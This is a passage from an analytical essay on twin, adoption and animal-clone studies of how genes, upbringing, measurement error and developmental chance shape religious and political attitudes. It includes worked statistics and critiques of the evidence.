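Joseph's criticisms of the Minnesota study, described earlier, mostly concern IQ. Contact between the twins is a more serious worry for attitudes, because twins who meet can influence each other's opinions more easily than each other's test scores. The 35 identical pairs in the religiousness study had spent an average of 68 weeks together before they were assessed.

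Bouchard and colleagues tested whether contact makes twins alike, in which case the pairs with the most contact should differ least. They correlated the size of each pair's difference with the time the twins had spent together before separation, their total contact and their years apart. Among identical twins, none of these correlations was statistically significant, and the largest was −0.15. Among fraternal twins, more contact was associated with smaller differences in extrinsic religiousness (−0.33). Bouchard and colleagues attributed this to chance because the identical twins did not show it.

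Chance is a reasonable guess, but the test was weak. With 35 pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.33 to be significant, so the test would usually miss a modest effect of contact. Many of the twins also filled in the religion questionnaire by post after their week of testing, in some cases long after, and the contact figures do not cover the time in between. A ten-year follow-up gives some reassurance. It added ten identical pairs who had had more years to keep in touch, and including them changed the intrinsic correlation from 0.37 to 0.35 and the extrinsic one from 0.24 to 0.30.

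Separated twins might also resemble each other because they went to similar homes. The Minnesota twins reported how much their childhood families had stressed religion and morality, and the reports of identical twins correlated at 0.32, which suggests some matching. But matching affects the twins' adult religiousness only if the family's emphasis does. Among 127 participants raised by unrelated families, the correlation between the family's emphasis and intrinsic religiousness was just 0.10. The emphasis has to act on each twin separately, so its contribution to the correlation between them is

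0.32 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.003

which is tiny beside the observed 0.37. This disposes of one feature of the homes, as the twins remembered it decades later. It doesn't cover everything that two homes can share, such as a country's dominant religion.

Joseph also points out that twins have the same birth year, and identical twins the same sex. If older people are more devout, two unrelated seventy-year-olds will seem similar in religiousness when everyone else in the sample is forty. The Minnesota team corrected the religiousness scores for age and sex, which should remove most of that effect.

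Joseph accuses the team of selective reporting because its 1990 IQ paper left out the fraternal twins. On religion and authoritarianism, however, the team did report on its separated fraternal twins, including the awkward result that they were more alike than identical twins in extrinsic religiousness. Selective reporting is therefore less plausible for these attitudes. But critics also object that the team has never let independent researchers inspect its raw data and case histories, so outsiders can't check, for example, whether the correlations would fall without the pairs who had known each other longest.

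### Thousands of pairs reared together

Surveys of twins reared together avoid tiny samples, but they need fraternal twins as a comparison to separate the effects of genes and upbringing. The psychologist James Olson and colleagues asked 195 identical pairs and 141 same-sex fraternal pairs 30 questions about their attitudes. Scientific American's *Genes May Hold Sway over Opinions* reports a possible genetic link for 26 of the 30. The clearest cases included attitudes to reading books, to abortion without restrictions and to the death penalty for murder. When the researchers grouped the questions into nine broader attitudes, six were significantly heritable, but non-shared environment accounted for the largest share of the variation.

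Olson's team also looked for ways genes could affect attitudes. Personality, physical characteristics and academic achievement all shared some genetic influence with the heritable attitudes. For example, naturally fast runners may come to like organised sport because they enjoy winning, without inheriting any opinion about sport. Identical twins would then agree about sport partly because both run fast.

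In a popular summary of the study, the economist Robin Hanson said that people's differences over abortion, immigrants and gender roles come mostly from genes, while those over education, capitalism and punishment come from experience. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Making fine distinctions in understanding hereditability of attitudes* (2006), doubted that the data support such a clear division. The zeros in the study's tables seemed to mark estimates that were not statistically significant, which does not show that genes have no influence.

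A much larger survey supports Gelman's doubt. *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005) analysed the answers of roughly 2,600 identical pairs and 1,700 same-sex fraternal pairs. The twins were found through Virginia's birth records or volunteered through an association of retired people. They read short phrases such as "death penalty" and said whether they agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Of the 28 items, capitalism had one of the highest heritabilities and abortion one of the lowest.

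The table gives some of the results, with the same-side percentages calculated from the correlations. For single items, the correlation is estimated for the leanings behind the answers rather than for the answers.

| Topic | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment | Identical pairs on the same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried couples living together | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 73% |
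| School prayer | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Abortion | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 72% |
| Capitalism | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 68% |
| Immigration | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 65% |
| Pacifism | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 61% |
| Average of 28 items | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 66% |
| Conservatism index | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 73% |
| Party affiliation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 69% |

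Identical twins correlated above 0.6 on four of the 28 items, all about sex or religion: the three at the top of the table and X-rated films. Fraternal twins were also unusually alike on these topics, so much of the extra agreement must come from something both kinds of twins share. This is how identical twins can agree more about abortion than about capitalism even though views on abortion are less heritable.

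The conservatism index adds up the 28 answers, counting each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1. Identical twins were more alike on this total than on the average item (0.65 against 0.47). This would happen if twins shared a general leaning but applied it to different issues. The political scientists suggest that personal experiences push single answers in different directions and that these effects cancel out in the total. But careless answers also cancel out, so the higher figure doesn't by itself show that twins are closer in their broad outlook than in particular opinions.

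The same survey recorded how far the twins had gone in school, which correlated at 0.86 between identical twins. Their typical gap in education was 37% of the gap between strangers, compared with 73% for the average political item. Two people with the same genes and home therefore end up nearly the same on some outcomes, but not in their political opinions.

Australian twins gave similar results on average. Across the 12 topics in both countries' surveys, the correlation between identical twins (heritability plus shared environment) averaged 0.44 in Virginia and 0.47 in Australia. Some topics differed much more. The heritability of attitudes to immigration was 0.32 in the American data and 0.07 in the Australian, where the question was about "nonwhite immigration". For attitudes to the death penalty, heritability was 0.31 in the American data and 0.48 in the Australian. The heritability of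 a political opinion can differ between countries, since the same words can mean different things in each.

In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, values are abstract goals that guide choices. These are closer to what a person stably pursues than opinions about conscription or property tax are. The theory arranges values along two dimensions. One runs from self-transcendence (concern for others) to self-enhancement (one's own power and success), and the other from openness to change to conservation (tradition and security). *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all the published twin studies of such values, found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values in most studies. Shared environment generally had weaker effects than genes, and non-shared environment contributed to every value.

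The heritability estimates in the review range from 24.5% to 85.7%. This range includes only statistically significant estimates, and in a small study an estimate has to be large to be significant, so the range is probably too high. The top figure, from a questionnaire about life goals, exceeds the 80% for height in the earlier worked example. It is more likely an extreme result from one sample than a sign that the questionnaire measures something more heritable than height.

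### Party, church and upbringing

Among the Virginia twins, party affiliation had lower heritability and a larger shared-environment component than any of the 28 opinion items. Fraternal twins correlated at 0.48, nearly as high as identical twins at 0.55, which gives estimates of 0.14 for heritability and 0.41 for shared environment. When the twins said whether they liked the Democrats and the Republicans, the estimates were 0.31 and 0.17, similar to those for the opinion items. Families seem to pass on party affiliation more effectively than feelings about the parties.

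The political scientists also use this result to defend the twin method, arguing that if it exaggerated genetic influence, it should have done so for party affiliation too. This is a fair point against the idea that the method finds genetic influence everywhere, but it isn't decisive. Parents and friends may treat identical twins more alike in ways that shape their tastes, while a party label passes to any two children in the same house, however differently people treat them.

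Religious affiliation, like party affiliation, is passed on mainly through upbringing, and genes play almost no part. The children of Methodists, for example, tend to become Methodists because their parents raise them that way. Religious belief and fundamentalism show more genetic influence. *Religious affiliation in twins and their parents* (1990) found that non-genetic influences were much stronger among twins who still lived together, and that there was a moderate genetic effect only among female twins who lived apart. Byrnes lists a nominal religion and a political party among the defaults that people pick up early and seldom revisit, and the twin results fit both examples.

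Adoption studies test the effect of upbringing more directly, because adoptive parents provide a home but no genes. In the Minnesota study, the correlation between a family's religious and moral emphasis and a participant's own intrinsic religiousness was 0.53 among the 42 people raised by biological relatives, compared with 0.10 among those raised by unrelated families. McCourt and colleagues found that several measures of the childhood home were associated with authoritarian attitudes in people raised by biological relatives, but not in adoptees. The obvious interpretation is that religious or authoritarian parents pass on genes as well as rules, and that the rules by themselves have little lasting effect.

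Bouchard and colleagues cite one result that counts against a strong genetic influence. The psychologist Bob Altemeyer found a correlation of 0.55 in authoritarianism between adoptive parents and their children, in 75 pairs. This was significantly higher than the correlation for biological parents and children, which would not be expected if genes were the main influence. Bouchard's group wanted to see the result repeated with older children, because fraternal twins become much less alike in their attitudes once they leave home, and adopted children may likewise come to agree less with their adoptive parents.

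Recent German research gives upbringing a larger role in authoritarianism. Christian Kandler, Jana Instinske and Edward Bell analysed answers from more than 5,000 members of 1,440 families, including twins, their parents and their other siblings. The twins were in three groups with average ages of 15, 21 and 27. Petrova (2026), in *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences*, reports that genes accounted for about the same share of the variation in authoritarianism as in social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchies in which one's own group ranks above others, but that the environmental influences differed. Authoritarian parents tended to marry each other, and to pass on their genes and also raise their children in homes that rewarded obedience. The home made almost no difference to social dominance orientation, and individual experiences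 outside it mattered much more.

Adoption itself may explain why these findings differ from those on the Minnesota adoptees. In an ordinary family, a child who inherits a taste for order also grows up with parents who insist on it. Adoption breaks this link between genes and home. A strict home might strengthen the taste in children who already have it but have little effect on others. Studies of adoptees would then find almost no effect of the home, while studies of ordinary families would find a substantial one. Age could also explain the difference, because the German twins were in their teens and twenties and the Minnesota twins were mostly in middle age.

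The influence of surroundings that only the twins shared was close to zero at 15 and considerable at 21 and 27, while the total genetic influence stayed roughly stable. The researchers had expected the family's influence to fade as the twins grew up. The results also conflict with the account in which inherited inclinations take over as young people choose their own surroundings. The evidence is thin, though, because the study compared different people at different ages rather than following the same people, and many of the differences between the age groups were not statistically significant.

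### Twins and spouses as company

Kandler and colleagues suspect that twins start discussing politics with each other around the age when they can first vote. If so, part of the apparent effect of a shared upbringing comes from the twins influencing each other. This influence would be strongest in twins who stay close, and it would make it harder to use twins reared together to test what a genome and a childhood home produce.

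Married couples can have similar attitudes without sharing a genome. In the Virginia survey, the average correlation across the same 28 items was 0.41 for spouses, not far below the 0.47 for identical twins. On school prayer, the correlations were 0.64 for spouses and 0.66 for identical twins. Couples are much less alike in personality. In the Minnesota study, the average correlation between spouses across 20 personality scales was 0.22. *Comparing the biological and cultural inheritance of personality*, an analysis of 29,691 Americans in 80 kinds of family and social relationship, also found that social attitudes and personality follow markedly different patterns within families.

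Marriage between like-minded people also lowers the twin estimate of heritability. The political scientists tried to correct for this using 304 pairs whose parents had both answered the survey. After they removed the effect of parental agreement, the correlation on the conservatism index barely changed for identical twins, at 0.64, but fell from 0.43 to 0.37 for fraternal twins. Estimated heritability rose from 0.43 to 0.53, and the estimate for shared environment fell from 0.22 to 0.11. Only 131 of these pairs were fraternal, so the drop of 0.06 in their correlation could easily be chance.

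Some couples may have persuaded each other after they married, but the political scientists think the similarity is too great for persuasion to explain all of it. Two people can hold much the same political views even when their genes, and presumably their innate rewards, are little more alike than those of strangers. The views of identical twins are only slightly more similar than those of spouses, although twins have nearly the same genes and often the same childhood.

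## Measurement error, unshared experience and chance as sources of twin differences

The standard twin model assigns every difference within an identical pair to a single share of variance, E, whether it comes from a religious conversion or a questionnaire box ticked by mistake. A mistaken tick is not a difference in values, so an estimate of how much twins' values differ must first remove measurement error from E.

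### Reliability and Spearman's correction

The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. The rest is error, caused by such things as misread questions, a bad night's sleep and indecision between "agree" and "uncertain". Researchers estimate reliability by giving people the same test twice, checking how well the answers to its questions agree with one another, or asking someone else about the same person.

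Error makes twins look less alike, because one twin's slips don't match the other's. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction that uses the reliabilities of the two measures, ρ<sub>1</sub> and ρ<sub>2</sub>:

r<sub>true</sub> = r<sub>observed</sub> / √(ρ<sub>1</sub>ρ<sub>2</sub>)

Twins take the same test, so the two reliabilities are equal and the denominator reduces to ρ. If the observed correlation is 0.5 and the reliability is 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

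We can use the same numbers to divide E into error and real differences. If the total variation is 1, twins share 0.5. Error accounts for 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which leaves 0.3 for real differences between twins. Error therefore makes up two fifths of E in this example, but removing it only slightly reduces how much twins differ in practice. The typical gap between twins falls from 71% to 61% of the gap between strangers, and the proportion of pairs who disagree on an evenly divided question falls from 33% to 29%.

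With a less reliable test, the correction matters much more. The table keeps the observed correlation at 0.5 and varies the reliability.

| Reliability | Corrected correlation | Error | Real difference | Typical real gap, compared with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 61% |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 53% |
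| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0% |

The conservatism index in the Virginia survey had an observed correlation of 0.65. If its reliability were 0.8, the correlation corrected for measurement error would be 0.81, and only 15% of the observed variation would come from real differences between twins.

The correction can also go too far. If people retake a test after a year, some will have changed their minds, and retest reliability counts those real changes as error. Twins' errors can also be correlated. Identical twins may share a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, which raises the observed correlation, and dividing by the reliability then inflates it further.

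Asking several people about each twin and averaging their answers reduces measurement error, because the individual errors cancel out. Scott Alexander's *Non-Shared Environment Doesn’t Just Mean Schools And Peers* reports that studies relying on people's own ratings usually attribute about 40% of the variation in personality to genes and 60% to non-shared environment. When the psychologists Riemann and Kandler combined self-reports, reports by other people and several different tests, they attributed 85% to genes and 15% to non-shared environment. Alexander concludes that much of the non-shared variation in the older studies was just measurement error.

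That conclusion is too strong, at least for values. If error alone explained the gap between 0.40 and 0.85, the reliability of a self-report would be 0.47 (0.40/0.85), which is very low. Combining reports removes errors, but it also discards anything true that only one observer can see. Friends can tell whether someone is talkative, but they may not know that she has stopped believing in God. The 15% could therefore understate how much twins differ in their private convictions.

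The choice of rater makes a large difference in children too. Gidziela, Malanchini and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the influence of non-shared environment (NSE) on symptoms of behaviour problems*, attributed 37% of the variance in behaviour problems to non-shared environment, including error, when parents rated their twins, 40% when teachers did, and 59% when the twins rated themselves. A parent applies the same standard to both twins, whereas the twins may interpret the same question differently. Attitude surveys nearly always use self-ratings, so their E probably includes a good deal of this difference in interpretation.

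Some measures also reflect luck, even when they are accurate. Alexander imagines identical twins who both deal cocaine in Philadelphia, one of whom happens to sell to an undercover officer. A study that measures criminality by convictions would find that these twins differ completely, although their inclinations are the same. Similarly, a study that measures political commitment by party membership could find a difference between equally committed twins if a canvasser had knocked on only one twin's door.

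In principle, E could consist entirely of error. According to *Developing SENSES*, a study that aimed to build better measures of pupils' unshared experiences, this is unlikely because some specific experiences explain small amounts of non-shared variation and the effects are somewhat stable over time.

### Differences within identical pairs

To find out which experiences make twins differ, researchers look for experiences that only one twin had, or had more of. Suppose that each twin's score Y is the sum of everything the twins share (S), the effect of some experience X, and a remainder e:

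Y<sub>1</sub> = S + bX<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>1</sub>

Y<sub>2</sub> = S + bX<sub>2</sub> + e<sub>2</sub>

Subtracting one line from the other gives

Y<sub>1</sub> − Y<sub>2</sub> = b(X<sub>1</sub> − X<sub>2</sub>) + (e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>2</sub>)

Subtracting one twin's score from the other's removes the part they share, which includes the effects of both genes and the common home. If the twin whom the parents treat more harshly also tends to behave worse, neither genes nor the common home can be the reason. The harshness may still be a response to the bad behaviour, because the subtraction does not show which came first.

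Gidziela and colleagues cite an early study of five-year-old identical twins that compared differences in how negatively the mother felt about each twin with differences in the twins' antisocial behaviour. The correlation was 0.49 when the mothers themselves rated the behaviour and 0.17 when teachers did. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation within pairs that the mother's feelings predict, which is 24% by the mothers' ratings and 3% by the teachers'. If half of all variation lies within pairs, the teachers' figure amounts to about 1.5% of the total.

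Other studies have produced similarly small figures. In 2000, Turkheimer and Waldron reviewed 43 papers that related differences in siblings' experiences to differences in how they turned out. Differences in parenting accounted for 2% of the variation between siblings, and differences in dealings with peers or teachers for 5%. All the measured experiences together accounted for 13%. The figures were half as large in studies that controlled for genes. Expressing them as shares of the total variation would at least halve them again, leaving about 3%. In an article the same year on the "three laws" of behaviour genetics, Turkheimer reported that the median for a single study's measures was below 2%. The third law is that genes and families together leave a substantial part of the variation in complex behaviour unexplained.

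Gidziela and colleagues made a much larger attempt, following up to 4,039 pairs of twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996. Parents answered hundreds of questions about each twin's early adversity, discipline and classroom, and about their own feelings towards each child. For each stage of childhood, the researchers combined the most useful answers into one score and used it to predict behaviour problems at the next stage. On average, the scores predicted 1.0% of the total variation in problems through non-shared environment when parents rated the problems, and 0.5% when the twins did. Together, the scores from preschool to adolescence predicted 0.2% of the variation in the behaviour problems the twins reported at 21 through non-shared environment, and 5% through genes, because children's genes are also associated with how people treat them.

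This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary differences in parenting, as parents report them, explain why twins differ. It is weaker evidence about experience in general, because the parents' answers hardly distinguished one twin from the other. Only 8% of the variation in the preschool scores and 14% in the adolescent scores was non-shared, so the scores captured little unshared experience that could predict differences between twins. Gidziela and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on parents' reports and did not cover extremes such as severe neglect. They also note some evidence that studies find stronger effects when researchers observe families directly.

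*Differences in Parenting Behavior are Systematic Sources of the Non-shared Environment* argues that parenting makes siblings differ in their behaviour problems. But such effects are modest and disappear when one person rates the parenting and another rates the child.

Dramatic events do not explain much either. The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler and a colleague interviewed pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had suffered from major depression. They expected to find turning points, but only one pair traced the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident in adolescence.

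None of these studies measured values, and the missing experiences may be easier to find for values than for the traits they did measure. *Do MZ twins have discordant experiences of friendship?* starts from the writer Judith Rich Harris's 1998 argument that friends and classmates socialise children more than parents do. Marriage is another candidate, because a twin's choice of spouse predicts far more about that twin's politics than any parenting score predicts about behaviour, though this is partly because people choose partners who already agree with them. Researchers could separate choice from influence by testing whether twins who agreed before they married came to disagree when their spouses held different views.

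### The gloomy prospect

The psychologist Robert Plomin, who introduced the term "nonshared environment" with David Rowe in 1981, has spent much of his career looking for its causes. In 1987 Plomin and Denise Daniels mentioned what they called a "gloomy prospect" that the important experiences might be unsystematic accidents that no study could predict. They thought it sensible to look for systematic causes first, but in 2000 Turkheimer declared that "the gloomy prospect is true."

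Turkheimer's version covers more than accidents, because an event that happens to both twins can still make them different. If their parents divorce, one twin may decide that marriage is a sham and the other may resolve to marry once and for good. What people do depends on who they have already become and changes them in turn, so a small difference can grow unpredictably. On this account, parents may matter a great deal to each child without making their children alike. The account also resembles the feedback loops in shard theory, where a person's present values determine which rewards they get next.

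Plomin (2024), in *Nonshared environment*, goes further and argues that the non-shared part is "real but random", where random means unpredictable, like the result of a roulette spin, rather than uncaused. The 1987 list of causes contained only measurement error and outside influences such as illnesses, birth order, parents and friends. Plomin now divides the possible causes into events outside the person and noise inside, so non-shared "environment" would include noise inside a cell. Twins might then differ even if exactly the same things happened to them, because bodies and brains do not develop in exactly the same way twice.

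Plomin's main evidence for internal noise is that genetically identical animals differ from one another even when researchers raise them in nearly uniform conditions. Several mechanisms might produce such noise in people, but it is easier to show that they make twins different than that the differences affect behaviour.

### Differences that begin in the womb

Identical twins can have unequal surroundings before birth. Czyz, Morahan and colleagues (2012), in *Genetic, environmental and stochastic factors in monozygotic twin discordance*, explain that this depends partly on when the embryo splits. If it splits within three days, as happens in 18% to 36% of identical pairs, each twin develops within its own outer membrane. Most other pairs split a few days later and share both an outer membrane and a placenta. Their blood supply can then be unequal, and in about 15% of such pregnancies one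 twin passes blood to the other. Poor growth in the womb is common among twins and is linked to later differences in height, intelligence and language. Czyz and colleagues say that an uneven placenta can be classed as environment or chance, depending on the definition.

Twins' DNA also begins to diverge early, although published figures for the number of differences vary widely. The figure of about 360 mutations per pair, which Byrnes and Alexander repeat, is an extrapolation rather than a count. According to Live Science, the researchers found early mutations in only two sets of twins. From these they estimated a rate of one change for every 10 million to 10 billion bases (DNA letters) copied, and extrapolated to the cell divisions of early development. Because that rate has a thousandfold range, it can't support a figure as exact as 359.

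A better figure comes from Iceland, where researchers sequenced the genomes of 381 identical pairs. *Differences between germline genomes of monozygotic twins* (2021) reports that the twins in a pair differed by an average of 5.2 early mutations. Science News Explores' *Some identical twins don't have the exact same DNA* adds that 38 pairs had no differences and 39 had more than 100. Those 39 pairs alone would raise the average above 10, so the two sets of figures must come from different counts. The 5.2 covers only mutations from early development, while the larger totals presumably include later ones.

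The number of such mutations found also depends on how thoroughly researchers search. *Genome Sequencing and Transcriptome Profiling in Twins Discordant for Mayer-Rokitansky-Küster-Hauser Syndrome* found just one across five pairs. The researchers read each stretch of DNA about 43 times on average, compared with 152 times for many of the Icelandic genomes, and a shallower search misses mutations that only some cells carry.

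Some mutations, called copy-number changes, delete or repeat a stretch of DNA. The published figures for these conflict more sharply. *Post-zygotic genomic changes in glutamate and dopamine pathway genes may explain discordance* cites one team that found them in all 19 pairs it examined and another that confirmed only ten in 159 pairs. Czyz and colleagues noted in 2012 that nobody had yet linked a copy-number change to a specific difference between twins.

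Five early mutations are very few compared with the several million inherited differences that underlie people's heritable traits. Most common traits depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so five random changes should rarely matter. *Functional landscape of genome-wide postzygotic somatic mutations between monozygotic twins*, a study of 30 healthy Japanese pairs, also found that such mutations accumulate mostly outside the parts of the genome that code for proteins. A single mutation can still have a large effect, as in pairs where only one twin has a genetic disease. For other pairs, it is reasonable to say that both twins inherited the same instructions for building a reward system.

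### Methylation and wiring

The twins' cells may use those instructions differently. In methylation, the cell attaches small chemical tags to its DNA, and these tags usually make nearby genes less active. Cells make mistakes when they copy the tags during division, and surroundings can also alter them. Plomin points out that across hundreds of thousands of sites on the genome, the average correlation between identical twins' methylation is only 0.14.

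The correlation of 0.14 seems to conflict with direct comparisons of twins. Czyz and colleagues describe a study of newborn identical twins whose methylation differed by only 3% to 4% at the sites examined. The study covered only four regions of the genome, but both results could be right. At a site where nearly everyone has the same level of methylation, even small measurement errors will be larger than the differences between people, so the correlation will be low even though the twins almost match. A correlation of 0.14 therefore doesn't mean that twins' methylation patterns are largely unrelated.

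A 2005 study compared methylation in 80 twins aged 3 to 74 and found larger differences in older pairs and in pairs with different lifestyles and medical histories. Mistakes in copying methylation may build up over a lifetime. Smoking or illness may also change a twin's methylation, in which case the differences would result from living differently rather than cause it. Most of the evidence comes from blood or cheek cells, because researchers can't sample the brains of living people.

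Random brain wiring is the candidate most directly relevant to values. The biologist Gerald Edelman predicted in 1987 that identical twins' brains would be wired differently in ways that affect how they work. The genome is too small to specify each synapse, so some random variation is almost certain. Genes also control the details of the body only loosely. Identical twins have different fingerprints, and according to Alexander, only about a fifth of left-handers' identical twins are also left-handed. But nobody has traced a difference in twins' political or religious views to a difference in wiring.

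Plomin also proposes a psychological kind of noise. The brain builds its picture of the world from incomplete signals, so two people may experience the same event differently. This describes the difference more than it explains it, because something must have made the twins perceive the event differently. That could be the wiring of their brains, their mood that day or anything that had happened to them before.

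### An argument by elimination

Plomin argues for chance partly by elimination. Researchers looked for large, systematic causes for thirty years and found almost none, so the differences that remain unexplained may be random. In *Nurture and Nonshared Environment in Cognitive Development*, Plomin and Kawakami (2025) extend the proposal to adult mental abilities. They find that growing up in the same home has almost no effect on these abilities by early adulthood.

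Many small experiences would produce the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 separate experiences each explained 0.03% of the variation in some attitude. Together they would explain 30%, which is all the real difference in the worked example above. Each would correlate with the attitude at only 0.017, and a study would need about 26,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a particular one. A study of a few thousand twins would usually find nothing.

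Genetics went through something similar when researchers looked for single genes with large effects on behaviour and their findings did not hold up. Much larger studies of the whole genome then found thousands of tiny effects. Gidziela and colleagues, Plomin among them, concluded from this that nobody should accept the gloomy prospect before exhausting the attempts to disprove it. In the 2024 paper, Plomin gives two reasons why experiences will be harder to find than genes. The first is that the search for genes is limited to the genome, whereas no one can list everything that might happen to a person. The second is that most genetic effects add up, while experiences may matter only in particular combinations.

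Whether twins differ because of noise or many small experiences affects what their differences imply about reward functions. The same reward function can produce different values if the twins have different experiences, or if random wiring outside the reward circuits makes them different learners. But noise could also affect how the reward circuits themselves grow, in which case the twins never had quite the same reward function. The non-shared part of the variation is equally large in all three cases, so its size can't be used to tell them apart.

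Plomin's argument is also explicitly about mental disorders and behaviour problems. A brief low mood may have very different causes from a lifelong faith. Studies of discipline and classrooms did not measure most of the things that could plausibly change someone's faith.

### How long the differences last

If the differences were only random error, they would not persist from one test to the next. For adult personality, Plomin cites a correlation of about 0.50 between non-shared effects measured five years apart. In the worked example, 0.2 of the variation was error and 0.3 was real difference, so without a correction for error, even permanent differences would correlate at only 0.3/0.5 = 0.60. On those assumptions, a correlation of 0.50 would mean that the real differences correlated at about 0.83 over the five years. Random error can't explain this persistence, but some of it could come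 from a lasting difference in how the twins use the questionnaire, for example if one always judges herself harshly.

Differences in behaviour problems are much less stable. *Genetic and environmental influences on conduct and antisocial personality problems* found that non-shared effects in childhood, adolescence and adulthood correlated at only 0.03 to 0.14, whereas genetic effects correlated at 0.39 to 0.67. The non-shared correlations may be low partly because the study compared conduct problems in the young with antisocial personality problems in adults. In a twin study of depression between the ages of 28 and 38, non-shared environment also contributed more to change than to continuity.

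A stable difference between twins could come from permanent differences in the brain or from one event with lasting consequences, such as a marriage. An unstable difference suggests either measurement error or repeated new chance events. The personality result is more relevant to values because people usually hold their values for years, and it suggests that much of the difference between adult twins is real and lasting. However, it doesn't show that twins who differ in their politics at forty will still differ at sixty.

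### Genes and the size of the gap

Some identical pairs are much more alike than others, and genes may be part of the reason. Assary, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Genetics of monozygotic twins reveals the impact of environmental sensitivity*, combined 11 studies with up to 10,896 identical pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much the twins differed on a trait, then searched the genome for variants more common in pairs with large differences. If a variant makes people more sensitive to their surroundings, twins who carry it should end up less alike than twins who don't.

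The study covered seven traits, including anxiety, depression, autistic traits and wellbeing, and found 13 statistically significant associations. Two were with single DNA variants, two with genes, and nine with groups of genes. Common variants were estimated to account for between 0% and 18% of the variation in the size of the gaps between twins, but none of these estimates differed significantly from zero. The highest, for attention problems and hyperactivity in adolescents, had a standard error of 11 percentage points.

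The clearest result was that adult twins with a higher genetic risk of depression differed more from each other in their depressive symptoms. Children did not show this pattern. An effect like this can be an artefact of the scale, because twins at low risk may both score near zero, which leaves little room for them to differ. Assary and colleagues adjusted the scores to reduce this problem, and their simulations suggested that it was unlikely to explain the result. They also caution that the measured differences between twins contain measurement error and may not be stable over time.

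If the finding holds, genes affect how much luck can change a person, as well as which traits the person tends to develop. One twin in a pair with a high inherited risk of depression might become ill while the other stays well, whereas twins with a low risk would both stay well whatever happened to them. Something similar might be true of religious or political commitment, but Assary and colleagues did not study either.

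## Experiments on genetically identical animals raised alike

Plomin's main evidence for internal noise comes from animals, because identical twins usually provide only two copies of a genome and nobody can keep their experiences the same. With animals, a researcher can breed dozens that are genetically identical, raise each one in the same kind of tank from its first day, and test them all repeatedly. Any lasting differences must then come from chance events inside the animals or from something the researcher failed to equalise.

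Testing each animal more than once also separates real differences from measurement error. Biologists report a behaviour's repeatability, which is the intraclass correlation used in twin research, calculated by grouping repeated scores from the same animal instead of scores from a twin pair. Among clones, repeatability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between the animals.

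### Gärtner's third component

Klaus Gärtner spent twenty years trying to find out why laboratory rats and mice differed so much despite every effort to make them alike. Many of the papers were in German, and Martin (2012) writes in *A gerontological perspective on Klaus Gartner's discovery* that few people cited the work until long after Gärtner reviewed it in 1990.

*Reduced levels of two modifiers of epigenetic gene silencing, Dnmt3a and Trim28* reports that inbreeding animals and standardising their care did not significantly narrow the range of their measurements, and that moving them into the wild did not widen it. Gärtner estimated that the environment after birth accounted for only 20% to 30% of the range in inbred mice's body weight, and attributed the rest to a "third component" besides genes and environment.

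Gärtner also created identical twins by splitting eight-cell embryos in half and placing each half in a different surrogate mother. Leao, Duque and Dietrich (2024) report in *What makes each of us unique?*, a review of research on individuality, that genes and shared environment again left 70% to 80% of the variation in body weight unexplained.

Inbreeding removes nearly all the genetic differences between the mice, so this percentage is a share of only the variation that remains. In the earlier example of human height, non-shared environment accounted for only 5% of the variation. If everyone had the same genes, its share would rise to 25% (0.05/0.20), even though chance would affect height no more than before. Gärtner's figure therefore doesn't show that chance matters more than genes in an ordinary population.

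Some variation was bound to remain, because complete control is impossible. *The presence of bifurcations as a ‘third component of individual differences’* (2012) argues that the more interesting results are how much remained and what happened when Gärtner deliberately changed the animals' genes and surroundings. But modest changes in the variation would have been hard to detect. Removing a quarter of the variance narrows the typical spread by only 13%, and doubling that quarter widens it by only 12%.

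Later work suggests that some of the noise arises in how cells silence genes. Mice with reduced levels of two proteins involved in silencing varied more than normal littermates raised by the same mother in the same cage. Genes can therefore affect how much an animal's traits depend on chance, and they may do the same in people at high inherited risk of depression.

Chance also seems to affect how long animals live. The roundworm *C. elegans* fertilises itself, so the worms of a strain are genetically identical. Even in highly uniform conditions, their lifespans vary so much that some normal worms outlive members of a long-lived mutant strain. Martin suspects that the worms' gene activity diverges as they age.

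### Random wiring in flies

The clearest evidence that developmental noise can change behaviour comes from insect brains. In the 1970s, researchers stained the same few nerve cells in genetically identical grasshoppers. Leao and colleagues report that the number of large cells depended on the genes, but their positions varied by several hundred micrometres. Genes also determined whether two cells connected, but not how many synapses they formed. This fits the view that genes determine the brain's overall plan, while much of the fine wiring is due to chance.

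Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, showed that such variation can affect behaviour. They put fruit flies one at a time between two black stripes that the fly could see but not reach. The flies walked back and forth between the stripes, some along a narrow path and others along a wide, wandering one. Each fly kept its style for days, with correlations of about 0.75 between tests.

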